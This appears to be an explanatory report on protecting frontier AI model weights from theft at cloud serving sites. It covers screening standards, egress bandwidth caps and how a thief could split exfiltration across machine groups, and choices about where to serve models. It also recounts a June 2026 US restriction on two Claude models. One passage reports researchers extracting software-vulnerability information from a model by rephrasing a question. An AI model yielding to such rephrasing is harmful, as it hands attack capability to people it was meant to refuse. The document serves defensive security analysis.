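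A site owned by a cloud company could in principle meet the standard, because the standard covers how a facility works and does not require the developer to own it. But the host would have to run the site very differently from a normal cloud region. Its technicians would need the highest sensitivity level, or an escort who has it.

Customers' prompts would be another problem. The standard requires software to screen all outside data, including prompts, before a model reads it, and people to review at least a sample of what the software flags. If a service received 100 million requests a day and the software flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have 100,000 flagged requests a day to sample from. Thiergart and colleagues also admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably detect malicious content written by a skilled attacker.

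The rule against direct network connections between enclaves in different buildings is easier to follow for serving than for training. It means that large transfers have to be made on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data repeatedly. A serving site needs only one delivery for each new model.

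### How a limit on outgoing data protects the weights

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a facility in a given time. It works because weights are very large and answers are usually small. The model with one trillion weights from the earlier example takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could send it out in about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits a second, the same theft would take about 22 hours.

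The cap can't be lower than the service's normal traffic. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out four megabytes a second, or a terabyte in about three days.

| Outgoing data | Rate (megabits per second) | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Fast data centre connection | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
| Slower connection | 100 | 22 hours |
| All the answers from the example service | 32 | 2.9 days |
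| A tenth of that, hidden among normal answers | 3.2 | 29 days |
| One of 100 machine groups that share the traffic equally | 0.32 | 289 days |

The last row shows why it is better to cap each group of machines separately. A thief who controls one group would need most of a year to send out the whole model. But a thief who controls all 100 groups can take a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in 2.9 days. Separate caps therefore do little against someone who has broken into a control plane that covers many machines, unless another cap applies to the whole site. The thief could also spread the theft across several sites.

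Larger services need looser caps. At 30 million tokens a second, a service sends out a terabyte of answers about every 2.3 hours. A rate that high is conceivable. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI services, handles about 25 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 290 million a second. That total covers many models, though, and probably includes prompts, which are often much longer than answers.

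A developer can tighten the cap by sending out less data. Many models write long private reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing it before the answer leaves the enclave. If reasoning made up 80% of the tokens in the example, removing it would cut the service's output to a fifth, and a thief limited to that rate would need more than 14 days instead of 2.9. Sending images makes a tight cap harder to keep, because a one-megabyte image takes as much data as 250,000 tokens of text.

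The thief can also speed up the transfer by storing each weight in half a byte instead of a whole one, which halves the file size but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a one-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket.

A cap mostly slows a theft, so its value depends on how quickly the defenders notice. If they need two days, a cap of 100 megabits a second is too high. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce a cap low enough to make theft impractical even if nobody notices it, but they have not yet proposed specific numbers.

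In May 2025, Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block traffic that looks like an attempt to steal the weights. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed. It said the work required it to learn how data leaves its systems, which also made attacks easier to detect.

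There seems to be no public evidence that these limits apply to Claude on Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic's published list of security controls for its partners does not include them. Anthropic could more easily impose limits where it runs the serving software itself, as on Claude Platform on AWS, but it has not said whether it does so there.

A tight cap is also hard to enforce in an ordinary cloud region. The building's connections carry traffic for thousands of other customers, so the host has to apply the cap to the machines that serve the model. The host also has to copy the weights to new machines and sometimes to new regions. Doing this over a network requires a fast route for the same weights the cap is meant to keep in, and a thief may be able to use that route.

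### Should a developer limit where it serves its models?

A developer has options between an SL5 building and a listing on every marketplace. It can store the weights in fewer places, serve the models itself, or keep its most capable models off other companies' clouds, though each option has a drawback.

| Option | Speed for users | Data residency | Revenue | Chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve from fewer regions | Slightly slower far away | Excludes customers whose data must stay in their country | Loses some of those customers | Less access to idle chips elsewhere |
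| Run the service itself | Little change | Depends on where the developer has machines | Loses customers who want the cloud company to handle their data | Developer must arrange the capacity |
| Keep the strongest models off marketplaces | Little change | Direct service may not cover every country | Puts some marketplace sales at risk | Host's own serving capacity can't help |
| Sell only weaker models | Often faster | No new problem | Probably the largest loss | Fewer chips needed per answer |

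Speed is a weak reason to serve a model from many regions. If the whole model runs in one place, an answer needs only one round trip, which takes at least 66 milliseconds between Stockholm and Northern Virginia. Claude Fable 5.2 takes about five seconds to write 500 tokens, so the distance adds roughly 1% to the wait. The delay matters more for an agent that makes many requests one after another, since a hundred of them would add about seven seconds.

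Data residency rules are harder to get around, because a bank that must keep its data in Europe cannot use a model that runs only in Virginia. The developer could serve these customers from one well-protected site in Europe instead of several ordinary ones, but some countries, such as India, may expect a site of their own.

How much a developer gains from using fewer regions depends on how thefts happen. In the earlier example, the yearly risk of theft is 1% at each serving site and 0.5% at the training cluster. If the risks at the sites are independent, cutting the number of sites from 20 to five reduces the total risk from 18.6% to 5.4%. If a thief can get the weights only through a control plane that all the sites share, the total risk is 1.5% with either 20 sites or five.

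Leaving a region also avoids the dangers there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres in the Middle East on 1 March. A damaged building is harder to guard, though these strikes were not attempts to steal weights. Brookings argues that governments should decide which AI systems and data can go in which countries, and under what conditions, instead of asking whether frontier AI belongs abroad. For example, a developer could keep its newest model in a few countries and serve an older one everywhere else.

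Feldman (2026) warns in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company can rent the server next door at a foreign site. This would not give the company access to the weights, but it might help the company look for flaws in the systems that keep customers apart. The same could happen in a US region if the cloud provider accepted the company as a customer.

A developer that runs the service itself can choose the software, set its own egress limits and keep its own records. Anthropic already does this with Claude Platform on AWS and the Azure version of Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Its customers can still pay through their usual cloud company, so it may keep much of the revenue. But some customers choose Bedrock because AWS processes their data and Anthropic cannot read it. According to Miller, OpenAI is testing a form of confidential computing that would keep prompts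 private from the company running the model. If it works well, customers will have less reason to object to a developer-run service.

A developer that runs its own service still depends on the hyperscalers, which own many of the chips. Anthropic could serve Claude itself on much of the computing power it has agreed to rent from them, but the machines would still be in their buildings. Taking over the service could also make theft of the weights more likely if the developer's staff are easier to trick than AWS's.

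Keeping the strongest models off marketplaces would protect the most valuable weights, but it could be expensive, and a parity clause might forbid it. Marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its strongest model accounts for 40% of those sales, and that half of the customers who use it would leave if they could not buy it there. Anthropic would then lose 0.48 × 0.4 × 0.5, or nearly 10%, of its revenue.

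A developer can also reserve a model for approved users and serve it from a few hardened sites. These users send less traffic, so each site can have a much tighter egress limit, and they may accept delays in return for special abilities. The restricted model would need weights that the developer does not also use in a public product. Claude Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable, so securing Mythos would achieve little while ordinary data centres hold Fable.

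A developer can avoid this problem by selling only weaker models. The best weights then stay in the training cluster and a few internal systems, and customers cannot copy the best model through queries. Smaller models also need fewer chips. But competition limits how much weaker the models can be, because open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. If a developer sold only models six months behind its best, many customers might switch to a rival's newest model or download an open one for free. Each developer would lose less business if all its main competitors did the same.

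### The US restrictions of June 2026

Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded on 12 June 2026, within days of the models' release, by announcing that it was taking both offline. It may have had no practical way to exclude only foreign nationals, since a company that sells to businesses usually doesn't know the citizenship of every employee who uses its model.

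As Roytburg describes it, the order restricted who could use the models, not where the weights were kept. Serving only from US data centres would not have satisfied it, because a foreign national in Ohio could still have sent requests. AWS probably had a copy of Fable 5 in Stockholm, one of the two regions where it had launched the model. There seems to be no public account of whether AWS had to delete that copy, or whether the order affected foreign engineers who maintained the serving machines. In principle it could have affected those engineers, because US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States.

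Amazon reportedly helped to trigger the order. According to media reports that Roytburg cites, Amazon's researchers tested Fable after its release and found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon told the White House about this, and the restriction followed. Some reports said Amazon had told Anthropic first.

Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for a model that writes secure code. One signer, Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal, pointed out that defenders also use such models to find flaws in their own software.

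Amazon's motives are also in dispute. It may have been sincerely worried, and it had a lot to lose as one of Anthropic's largest investors. But it sells rival models through Bedrock and develops its own. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases".

Amazon's reported test did not require access to the weights, since any customer could have rephrased the question. The restriction was also a response to misuse, not theft. Taking a model offline stops people from sending it requests, but the stored copies remain until someone deletes them. A thief who already had the weights could have kept using the model after paying customers lost access.

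Later models were not restricted in the same way. By November, AWS was accepting requests for Fable 5.1 from regions around the world, though it no longer named Stockholm among the places where the model can run. The events of June may have made Anthropic or AWS more cautious about keeping weights overseas, but neither seems to have explained the change publicly.
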